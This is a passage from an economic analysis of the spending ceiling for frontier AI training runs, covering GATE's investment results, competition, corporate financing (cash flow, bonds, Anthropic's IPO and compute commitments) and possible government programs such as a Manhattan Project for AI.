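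The calculation is more useful in reverse, as a test of a ceiling someone else has proposed. At a 10 percent discount rate, a developer that expected to capture 1 percent of world output would need a 14 percent chance of success to justify spending 1 percent of US GDP. A developer that expected to capture 0.1 percent couldn't justify that spending even if success were certain.

### What GATE's planner spends

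Epoch AI's GATE model applies similar reasoning to the world economy. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a planner who divides each year's world output between consumption and investment in computing hardware, research on chips or software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also decides how to divide computing between training AI systems and running them. A computer program adjusts these choices for each year over several decades until it can't find a change that would make people better off over their lifetimes. In the default version, the planner knows what computation will achieve and counts the benefits to everyone, so p and s are in effect both 100 percent.

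The payoff from training comes from automating tasks. The default assumptions are that AI can already do 10 percent of the world's tasks and that this share starts to rise at a training run of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, counting better methods as extra FLOP. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15 percent of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Running a trained system for longer can replace part of this training. Potlogea and Ho find that world output may grow by more than 20 percent a year even when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks.

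Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reports that the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of gross world product (GWP), nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI because the potential gains are so large. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho put the figure at $25 trillion for 2025, or 24 percent of GWP. Both figures cover all AI investment, including chip factories and research, so they can be compared with Davidson's limit of 10 percent of GWP but not with a ceiling on spending for a single training run.

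The planner spends this much even though computing capacity is expensive to expand and wears out quickly. With the default settings in *GATE*, adding half as much computing capacity in one year as the world already has costs almost four times the normal price. Doubling capacity, before allowing for wear, costs ten times the normal price. Hardware then loses 30 percent of its capacity a year, so half of it is gone in a little over two years. Both effects reduce what a dollar buys, but the higher price of building quickly also gives the planner a reason to start long before AI earns much.

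The result also does not depend on a patient planner. The model discounts future consumption by 5 percent a year and gives less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer. If consumption per person grew 20 percent a year, the combined discount rate would be about 34 percent.

Epoch AI calls the default spending figure unrealistic and advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. It also notes in the documentation that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan. Potlogea and Ho admit they don't fully understand why real investors spend so much less. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes, expect physical work to be costly to automate, or follow each other. They also accept that investors may see a mistake in the model. Even so, they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

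Potlogea and Ho also tried two settings that were more cautious. In one, the planner underestimates the value of research, to imitate firms whose discoveries also benefit their competitors. In the other, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. The first setting barely changed initial investment, and the two together lowered it from 24 to about 15 percent of GWP.

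The 15 percent figure is still a poor guide to what private firms would spend. The research setting affects only research into chips and software, so the planner still counts the full benefit of the hardware. Even in the pessimistic case, AI would do 30 percent of tasks and produce an enormous boom. An investor who feared that AI would stall near its present level, or that competitors would take the profits, would spend far less.

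### How rivalry can raise spending

GATE has a single decision maker, so it can't show what happens when several firms compete for the same profits. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that in a winner-take-all market some firms may overinvest to strengthen their claim to monopoly profits.

Suppose firms compete for a prize with an expected value of 1 percent of GWP, as in the undiscounted example, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A single owner of all the firms would spend as little as possible, since extra spending changes only which firm wins. Two rivals would each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or $316 billion, which is about 1 percent of US GDP. Five rivals would each spend about $200 billion, for a total of 80 percent of the prize's value. In this contest, additional rivals raise total spending but reduce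 each firm's budget, so more competition could lower the cost of the largest training run while raising the sector's investment.

Competition also makes waiting risky. By Epoch AI's estimates, better chips and methods cut the cost of a given result by about three-quarters in a year. In the example with a 10 percent chance, a 1 percent share and a 10 percent discount rate, a developer without rivals would save 0.14 percent of GWP by waiting a year and lose 0.06 percent from the delay, so it should wait. If a rival would take the whole market in the meantime, waiting would cost 0.61 percent of GWP, and the developer should start at once.

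Investors who expect full automation should accept very large budgets even without a race. If AI took over all the work people are now paid for and one developer kept a quarter of its value, the developer would earn about 10 percent of world output. In the table above, a 50 percent chance of that justifies spending 12 percent of GWP. Anyone who holds these beliefs and still caps spending at 1 percent of GDP needs another reason for the cap, such as a shortage of chips or the difficulty of raising the money.

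### How rivalry and diminishing returns can lower it

The same competition can greatly reduce a developer's profit. A developer earns ten years of profit only if its rivals take at least ten years to catch up, and catching up quickly gets cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, before any improvement in chips. Rivals can also use distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one.

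If the developer's lead lasts one year instead of ten, its optimal spending in the undiscounted example falls from $380 billion to $38 billion. If competition also cuts the developer's share of world output that year from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, optimal spending falls to $3.8 billion, or about 0.01 percent of US GDP. That is close to the earlier estimate of what OpenAI might spend on all its final runs in 2026. Customers would still get most of the benefit of the new system, but the developer couldn't use that benefit to pay for the run.

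Larger runs may also buy less improvement per dollar. If ten times the spending raised the chance of success by only a tenth, instead of doubling it, e would be 0.04 and the best level of spending in the undiscounted example would be about $52 billion. The shift towards post-training that the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes could be a sign of such diminishing returns. It is weak evidence, though, since developers might equally have shifted because post-training had become better value.

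AI that speeds up AI research could reverse the decline. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more chips or people if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the gain per point at roughly 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. A developer that expected to cross the threshold first could justify a much larger training run. But they warn that AI might improve mainly at AI research and not much at the work customers pay for.

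### Whose beliefs set the ceiling

Using a ceiling based on expected returns in a timeline model is circular. The ceiling depends on the probability that an enormous training run will produce a transformative system, and the model uses the ceiling to estimate when such a system will arrive. A forecaster who starts with a probability of 50 percent gets a ceiling fifty times as high as one who starts with 1 percent, and the higher ceiling makes an early date more likely in the model. Using GATE's spending figures in Cotra's model would be more directly circular, because GATE takes its estimate of the computation needed for full automation from her report.

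A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by asking what developers and their investors believe, since they decide how much to spend. A skeptic might reasonably choose a high ceiling if investors are optimistic, just as someone who doubted the railways in 1845 could still have predicted a lot of construction.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer these beliefs from capital expenditure. They assume that firms invest until the expected yearly return on the last dollar just covers depreciation and the return investors require. On this assumption, the AI sector must become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the $1.09 trillion they expect five large technology companies to invest in 2027. That increase would by itself add 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. By contrast, in the most modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios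 for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

The inference works only if firms are investing for the returns. If some are overspending to stay ahead of rivals, Wachter and Wachter would mistake this for optimism about productivity. The $1.09 trillion is their own estimate, because no company had issued formal guidance for 2027. Capital expenditure pays for many uses of AI, so the result doesn't show what anyone expects a single enormous training run to earn.

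A forecaster can start from AI's existing revenue without estimating the probability of transformative AI. Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be technically feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that developers' revenue, if it keeps growing on recent trends, would match the investments of more than $100 billion that the trend in frontier training implies for 2030. One hundred billion dollars is about 0.3 percent of US GDP in 2026. Extending the revenue trend far enough to pay for a run at Cotra's cap would again require a view about how much of the economy AI can take over.

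Investors will also revise their expectations as they see results. In GATE's uncertainty setting, the planner drops pessimistic assumptions as larger systems automate more tasks, and then revises the investment plan. A timeline model could similarly raise its ceiling after a large training run earns back its cost and lower it after one that doesn't. Fixing the ceiling at one percentage until 2100 means assuming that decades of results wouldn't change investors' expectations.

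## What firms could finance

A developer may be unable to raise the money for a training run even if it expects the run to earn back its cost. A run at Cotra's cap of 1 percent of US GDP would cost $318 billion in 2026. The cap uses rental prices, so a developer could pay that sum as rent during the run, but somebody would first have to buy the chips. If the hardware lasts five years, a six-month run at the cap would need about $1.6 trillion of it, and a nine-month run about $1.1 trillion.

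Google owns chips and trains frontier models on them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent chips, so they have to finance the $318 billion, and a cloud company or its lenders have to finance the $1 trillion or more.

### Operating cash flow

A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after running costs and before investment. The table uses Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, as The Irish Times reports them. The cash-flow column is capex plus any surplus or minus any shortfall.

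| Year | Capex | Operating cash flow | Capex as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $252 billion | 38% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $603 billion | 69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $801 billion | $708 billion | 113% |

The five companies' cash flow is still growing quickly, by about 17 percent in 2026, but their capex is nearly doubling.

Whether capex exceeds cash flow in 2026 depends on the estimate. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) quotes a JPMorgan forecast of $697 billion for the five largest builders, just within the cash flow in the table. In *Power without delivery*, Moody's expected about $785 billion from six companies, although it counted only the cloud division's part of Amazon's spending. Some companies raised their spending plans during the year, so the higher figures are probably more accurate. In testimony to the Senate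 Banking Committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

Among the five companies, Oracle's capex exceeds its cash flow by 138 percent and Amazon's by 36 percent, while Alphabet and Microsoft still spend slightly less than they take in. Alphabet planned in February to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to Apricitas (2026), so its annual cash flow is probably around $200 billion. Paying for a training run at the cap would take more than a year and a half of that cash flow and leave nothing for the data centers Alphabet is already building.

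### Cash holdings and debt

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That was most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to prospectus figures in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It raised another $117.6 billion in November. Its June holdings and the November raise total $249 billion, before subtracting fees and its spending in between. The five-year-old company had therefore raised more than three-quarters of the price of a training run at the cap, though it needs the money for computing it has already ordered.

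The big cloud companies have turned to borrowing. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) reports that they issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and that they issued more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Bank of America expected them to borrow around $140 billion a year over the next three years, which already looks low. JPMorgan projected that all financing related to AI and data centers would be about $300 billion a year for five years. One training run at the cap would cost slightly more than one year of that financing.

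Van Nieuwerburgh finds that publicly rated debt is a small share of data center financing and that much more comes from syndicated bank loans, which several banks share, and from private credit, meaning loans by investment funds. Little information about either is public. His March draft gives a Morgan Stanley projection of about $1.15 trillion in debt for 2025 to 2028, with $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance. That total, which covers four years of borrowing for every purpose, would be about equal to the cost of the hardware for one nine-month training run at the cap.

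Developers have a harder time borrowing than cloud companies. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5 percent. If it could borrow $318 billion at that rate, it would owe $27 billion a year in interest, more than its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Debt is a poor way to finance a very large training run. If the run produces a system that transforms the economy, the lender still receives only the agreed interest, and if the run fails, the lender may lose most of the loan. Shareholders lose too if it fails, but they keep the gains from a success. An investor who gives the run a 20 percent chance of an enormous payoff might reasonably buy shares in the developer but refuse to lend to it.

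### New shares

Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026). Before fees, it raised $91.6 billion from the offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies. Press reports from the day of pricing give $81.3 billion for the offering because the banks had not yet used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic had also raised $65 billion privately in May, so it raised about $183 billion from new shares and similar instruments within six months, or 57 percent of the cost of a run at the cap.

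The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar claims. At that valuation, it could raise $318 billion by selling new shares equal to a little over a sixth of the enlarged company. Finding buyers would be harder, since they would have to invest more than three times the amount raised in the largest offering to date.

Share prices also move quickly. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A developer that planned to fund a training run by selling new shares could lose a third of its budget in five weeks.

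Most of the seven companies in the private sale supply Anthropic with chips or computing, directly or through others. Some of their money will return to them as orders, so suppliers have a reason to fund a customer's growth that ordinary investors lack. But their $26 billion would cover only about three months of the computing Anthropic has ordered.

### Customers' money

A developer might ask its customers to pay for the next model in advance, but Anthropic doesn't currently sell that way. Many customers pay for what they use, and individuals can pay a monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). About 250 customers spend $10 million or more a year, and each would have to prepay $1.3 billion to cover a run at the cap. Governments or a few very large companies might pay that much for early access to a model they badly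 wanted, but nobody has reported such a deal near that scale.

Advance commitments matter more when the AI company is the customer. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing. A cloud company or data center developer can borrow from a bank against a contract like that.

### Leases and separate companies

BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes an arrangement, often used for this borrowing, in which several investors set up a separate company to build and own a data center. The investors put in some of the money and the company borrows the rest, often from private credit funds. A cloud company usually takes a minority stake, signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing, and may guarantee some payments. The cloud company then pays rent over many years instead of a large sum at the start, and most of the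 debt stays off its balance sheet.

Meta's Hyperion project has about two gigawatts of capacity and a total investment of around $30 billion, and Meta sold 80 percent of its ownership. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* reports about $27 billion of debt for a Meta-linked project, apparently Hyperion.

The $30 billion probably pays for very few chips. At the prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the buildings and power connections for two gigawatts would cost $26 billion and the computing equipment another $56 billion. He notes that outside lenders mainly finance buildings and power, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost, while the cloud companies pay for much of the equipment themselves. Mondaq describes the market for loans secured on chips as growing fast, but chips are still the hardest part of a data center to finance with outside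 money because they lose value so quickly.

Leasing gives companies access to more lenders, but they still owe the payments. Some analysts estimate that the cloud companies' future lease commitments are now as large as their reported debts. Any estimate of how much more a company can borrow should therefore count both.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts its annualized revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. Computing and infrastructure costs equaled 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

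OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September, so the true level is uncertain. If it was $50 billion, it equaled what OpenAI had committed to computing for 2026, and investors had to pay for everything else.

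Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments have risen quickly, partly because it kept signing contracts and partly because the totals include different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that an earlier, confidential prospectus showed at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of which Anthropic would owe regardless of use. The public filing in October left the total blank, and press estimates of up to $807 billion included some conditional deals. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the newest figure, $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements have no fixed dollar amount.

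A yearly figure is more useful for sizing a training run. Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026) estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost Anthropic an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. To keep compute costs at 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $187 billion a year, more than twice its annual rate in October.

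Anthropic's one large way to cut the bill is to cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $37 billion a year. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. That protects Anthropic if demand disappoints, but SpaceXAI could also withdraw the chips during a nine-month training run.

### What one firm could put into one run

The $103 billion is mostly rent, so it can be compared fairly directly with Cotra's cap. If Anthropic used about 7 percent of its computing for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would together cost $7 billion a year, or 0.02 percent of US GDP. If it instead used two-thirds of its chips for a single nine-month run, that run would take half of the year's computing and cost about $51 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP.

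Even the larger run would be only a sixth of the cap, and it would require a very unusual decision. Serving customers used up to 27 percent of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so the run would need about two-thirds of the rest. Taking chips away from customers instead would be expensive, because each dollar of computing used to serve them brought in nearly $7 of revenue, and Anthropic had more demand than it could meet.

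A company that owns its chips could go somewhat further. Amazon planned in February to invest $200 billion in 2026. If a company invested that much in data centers every year, with 68 percent going to hardware that lasts five years, it would eventually own hardware that had cost $680 billion. Using that hardware for half a year would cost $68 billion in amortization, or about $136 billion at rental prices, which is 0.43 percent of GDP. To reach the cap, a company would have to invest about $470 billion a year for five years. That annual amount is two-thirds of the combined cash flow of all five big builders in 2026.

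### The revenue at which a one-percent run becomes affordable

A developer that pays for computing out of revenue can afford a run when:

revenue = cost of the run ÷ (share of revenue spent on computing × share of the year's computing used in the run)

The table holds the cost at $318 billion and uses Anthropic's 55 percent for the share of revenue spent on computing.

| Share of the year's computing in the run | Revenue needed | As a share of 2026 US GDP | Multiple of Anthropic's October pace |
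|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 | $8.3 trillion | 26% | 102 |
| 20%, AI 2027's share for training | $2.9 trillion | 9% | 36 |
| 50%, two-thirds of the chips for nine months | $1.2 trillion | 3.6% | 14 |

A developer that divided its computing normally would need revenue equal to a quarter of the American economy. The last row is less far-fetched, but it assumes that the company commits most of its research computing to one model. If outside investors let a developer spend all its revenue on computing, as OpenAI roughly did in 2026, the revenue required in the last row falls to $640 billion.

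For comparison, CNA reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the AI industry already needs to earn about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to give investors the return they expect on the present buildout. Revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent a year to reach that from about $100 billion in combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, or about 75 percent a year from the October figures, which total $131 billion for the two companies.

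If US GDP grows 5 percent a year in current dollars, the cap will be about $426 billion in 2032, and a developer willing to use half its computing for one run will need $1.5 trillion of revenue, about two-fifths of the $3.7 trillion. So if the buildout pays off as investors hope and one company takes a very large share of the market, that company could just afford a run at the cap in the early 2030s. If revenue falls well short, the run will be unaffordable and many of the data centers will be in financial trouble too.

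Investors had already assumed much of this growth. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40 to 50 percent. The prospectus later showed much higher margins, so less revenue might be enough to justify that valuation, but the valuation at the offering was also 50 percent higher. If Anthropic earned the revenue PitchBook calculated and used half its computing for one training run, it could spend $95 billion to $124 billion on the run, or about 0.25 to 0.32 percent of GDP in 2030. If it divided its computing in the normal way, the run would take about 0.04 percent of GDP.

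### Revenue growth or lenders

Optimists expect revenue to keep raising the amount developers can spend. The best evidence is that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit. Anthropic's stock offering also succeeded in a bad market. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, yet the shares sold above their target range and closed 17 percent higher on the first day.

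Wachter and Wachter infer investors' beliefs from capital spending, and in their scenarios AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. Revenue of 3.6 percent of GDP for one developer would be a little under half of the AI sector at the low end and less than a tenth at the high end. This is only a rough check, because revenue and a sector's share of output are different measures. The scenarios also assume that today's investors are right, which is the point in dispute.

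Some signs already suggest that improvement may not be steady. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent, less than half as fast as in the quarter before, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers training on Claude's answers. Anthropic loses the income from those developers if they catch up or it shuts them out.

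Pessimists expect lenders to stop lending before revenue arrives. By the summer of 2026, investors wanted higher interest to lend to Google, Amazon and Meta, and insurance against a default by Oracle cost more than it had in years. For CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, the price of such insurance implied roughly a 50 percent chance of default within five years. That probably overstates the danger, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk, but a company that lenders view this way can't add much debt.

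Most investors now expect AI capex to slow meaningfully in 2028, a Wells Fargo analyst told clients, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*. Pantheon Macroeconomics expects growth to slow in 2027 as chips, power equipment and labor run short and borrowing costs rise, but doubts these constraints will stop the buildout while financing remains available.

Lenders may also limit how much they will lend against any one developer. A fund can hold loans to a dozen data centers owned by a dozen companies and still depend on one tenant for repayment. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modeled this in November 2026, in a buildout financed with nearly 60 percent debt. According to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, private losses in a bad scenario were about 30 percent lower when the model stopped missed payments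 from spreading between key firms. Hardware for a training run at the cap would be an extreme case, because more than a trillion dollars of equipment would depend on one developer's ability to pay.

*The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) suggests watching how fully companies use their data centers, how much cash the data centers generate, whether markets can absorb the debt, and whether new sites get power. For developers, the most useful figure is computing spending as a share of revenue once the capacity on order arrives. If Anthropic is paying $103 billion a year for computing in 2028 and the share is still near 55 percent, revenue has kept up, and a forecaster should raise the limit for private training runs. An investment-grade rating for a developer would be another reason to raise it.

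Signs that lenders were limiting spending would include failed or smaller bond sales, shorter loans on chips, and cloud companies having to guarantee more of their tenants' rent. Cancelled computing contracts would also be a warning, especially if the developer cancelled because it couldn't raise money rather than because it had found cheaper chips.

In late 2026, shareholders were willing to give Anthropic record sums, while lenders were becoming wary of the companies that build data centers for developers like it. Aldasoro and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in January, with share prices far ahead of what debt markets implied. A very large run needs money from both groups, so the more cautious group sets the limit unless the developer can fund the hardware with equity alone. The ceiling for private runs before 2030 could exceed about 0.3 percent of US GDP only if revenue grew faster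 than PitchBook's valuation assumed, or if investors accepted far more risk on a single model than they have so far.

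## What states could spend

A government can pay for a training run that lenders have refused to finance, because it can repay its debt from future taxes regardless of what the run earns. The US defense budget was $954 billion in 2025, according to Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026). A run at Cotra's cap of $318 billion would cost a third of that.

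### Guarantees, priority orders and pooled computing

A government can also help without buying chips. If it promised to rent a data center for five years, a bank could lend against that promise much as it now lends against a cloud company's lease, but with far less risk of default. Federal accounting generally charges the budget only for the expected loss on a loan guarantee, so Congress would need to provide about $100 billion to guarantee $1 trillion in loans with an expected loss of 10 percent.

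The US government gets most of its emergency powers over industry from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Levin (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony for the Congressional Research Service, that the president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any other. The president can also offer loans, guarantees and purchase commitments to companies that expand production. In April 2020 the health department used the priority power to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors, but it still had to pay $489.4 million for them.

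The act comes with very little money. Congress gave its fund at least $4.4 billion over fiscal years 2020 to 2025, which is 1.4 percent of the price of one run at the cap. The fund can't carry more than $750 million from one year to the next, so an administration can't save up for a large purchase. Before spending from it, the president must find that industry can't reasonably be expected to meet the need without help. That would be hard to argue about AI chips while companies are investing $1 trillion a year. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that the administration used the act for $150 million of fuel projects in October 2026. Congress must keep renewing the act, and Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that it lapsed in October and November 2025.

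For a very large training run, the most useful power would be to combine rival firms' chips. The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers computing. Levin points out that Congress let the president's power to take property under the act lapse in June 1953. So the president might be able to demand first claim on a cloud company's computing and pay rent for it, but couldn't use this act to seize the data center.

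Nobody has tested that reading, though officials have come close. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to get unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. Experts quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said no government had ever used it to dictate a company's terms of service. In November the Washington Post reported that defense officials had discussed using the act to press Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* explains that the law doesn't let a president choose a company's managers, but one official said the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that the Pentagon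 denied the conversations took place.

### Epoch AI's "Manhattan Project for AI"

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission named no sum, but it asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for government orders.

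In July 2025 Epoch AI worked out what such a project could train. It assumed that the government would start the project, pool private computing and spend a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It took 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year, for the first and 0.8 percent, or $244 billion, for the second, which is NASA's whole budget in its peak year. The calculation uses the higher figure for three years:

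1. Chips and other hardware take 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year and $586 billion in total.
2. A dollar buys as much computing speed as it did with Nvidia's H100 chip in the first year and 30 percent more in each later year.
3. The chips all work on one run for 100 days, at 8-bit precision and 40 percent of their top speed.
4. The run therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

As a check, Epoch AI projected Nvidia's sales. The United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware and would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would equal 27 million H100s, which Epoch AI said could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Under the assumptions in step 3, the same chips would perform only about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ is more reliable than the higher figure. The headline estimate is about 500 times the compute of the largest training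 run known at the time and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

Even this project would stay well below Cotra's cap. If $586 billion of hardware lasts five years, a 100-day training run on it has an amortized cost of $32 billion, or 0.1 percent of US GDP. At rental prices, the run might cost 0.2 percent of GDP.

Epoch AI's electricity estimate looks much too low. It calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. It appears to have multiplied the chips' power draw by 0.4, the fraction of their top speed that a training run achieves, but a chip that spends time waiting for data still draws most of its power. Without that step, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. A later Epoch AI figure of $30 billion per gigawatt implies about 20 gigawatts for $586 billion of hardware.

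A state could spread the training run over many existing data centers so that it would not need so much power in one place. Epoch AI considered a single site because that is the hardest case to power.

### What has changed since July 2025

The United States had not started a project on this scale by December 2026, so the three years of purchases can't be completed before the end of 2027. A government that began in 2027 would have to rely mostly on chips that companies already owned.

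Those companies have bought far more AI hardware than Epoch AI expected. It assumed American purchases would average $230 billion a year through 2027. In 2026 the five big builders alone are probably spending about $380 billion on hardware for American sites, if 70 percent of their capex stays in the country and 68 percent of that pays for hardware. A state program with NASA's peak share of GDP would have about $254 billion a year, less than a third of the five companies' worldwide capex. Pooling now matters more than the state program's own budget. Epoch AI estimated that pooling alone, without faster construction of power plants, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing.

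Two of its assumptions about electricity have also weakened. The first was that the government could requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but Levin's account of the lapsed powers contradicts this. The second was that developers would get gas turbines quickly. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, reports waits of up to six years for the largest turbines and manufacturers' order books that were full through 2027. Priority orders could give a national project turbines that a power plant had already ordered, but this would delay the plant.

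Epoch AI listed other reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons to start such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. Developers also run a series of smaller experiments before a big run to find out what breaks, and a government can't speed these up much by spending more.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more ambitious forecast a year earlier. He expected companies to provide most of the money, with governments joining in as AI became important to national security. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of an essay series he published in June 2024, contains these rough projections:

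| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Its power | World AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

His investment forecast has been too low so far. The sector's capital spending is about $1 trillion in 2026, twice what he forecast for the year and a level he had expected it to reach in 2027.

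The trillion dollars is the price of building the cluster, including its power supply. Aschenbrenner preferred this figure to the cost of renting the cluster for the length of the run, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months. But it isn't comparable with Cotra's cap. If 68 percent of the trillion went to hardware and one run used the whole cluster for nine months, the run's amortized cost would be about $100 billion. That would be 0.26 percent of US GDP in 2030, assuming growth of 5 percent a year in current dollars. At rental prices, the run would cost about 0.5 percent of GDP, or half of Cotra's cap.

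A government would probably have to be involved in an investment as large as the one in the last row. That investment, $8 trillion, would be about a fifth of US GDP in 2030, and Situational Awareness estimates that it would require about as much electricity as the country generated in 2024. The chips would take four times TSMC's most advanced production capacity that year. Aschenbrenner suggested that even the trillion-dollar cluster might need a "national consortium". He also thought that AGI would probably need a cluster costing only about $100 billion or less, so his argument doesn't depend on the biggest one.

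He considered power the main constraint and thought the country could solve it with natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could fuel a 100-gigawatt cluster, and the power plants would cost around $100 billion and take about two years to build. He called the barriers "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments and slow permits. But the turbine shortage Dubach describes is also a barrier, and a president can't remove it by changing the permit rules.

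### China, the Gulf and everyone else

The research firm TS Lombard, whose estimates Forbes Croatia reports, expects the United States to account for more than 80 percent of the $800 billion in global spending on AI and data centers in 2026. US spending would equal about 2 percent of the country's GDP. Saudi Arabia and Norway come next as a share of output, at 0.7 percent each. China spends about 0.4 percent, the euro area 0.2 percent and Canada 0.15 percent. These figures include private investment, so they don't show what each government pays.

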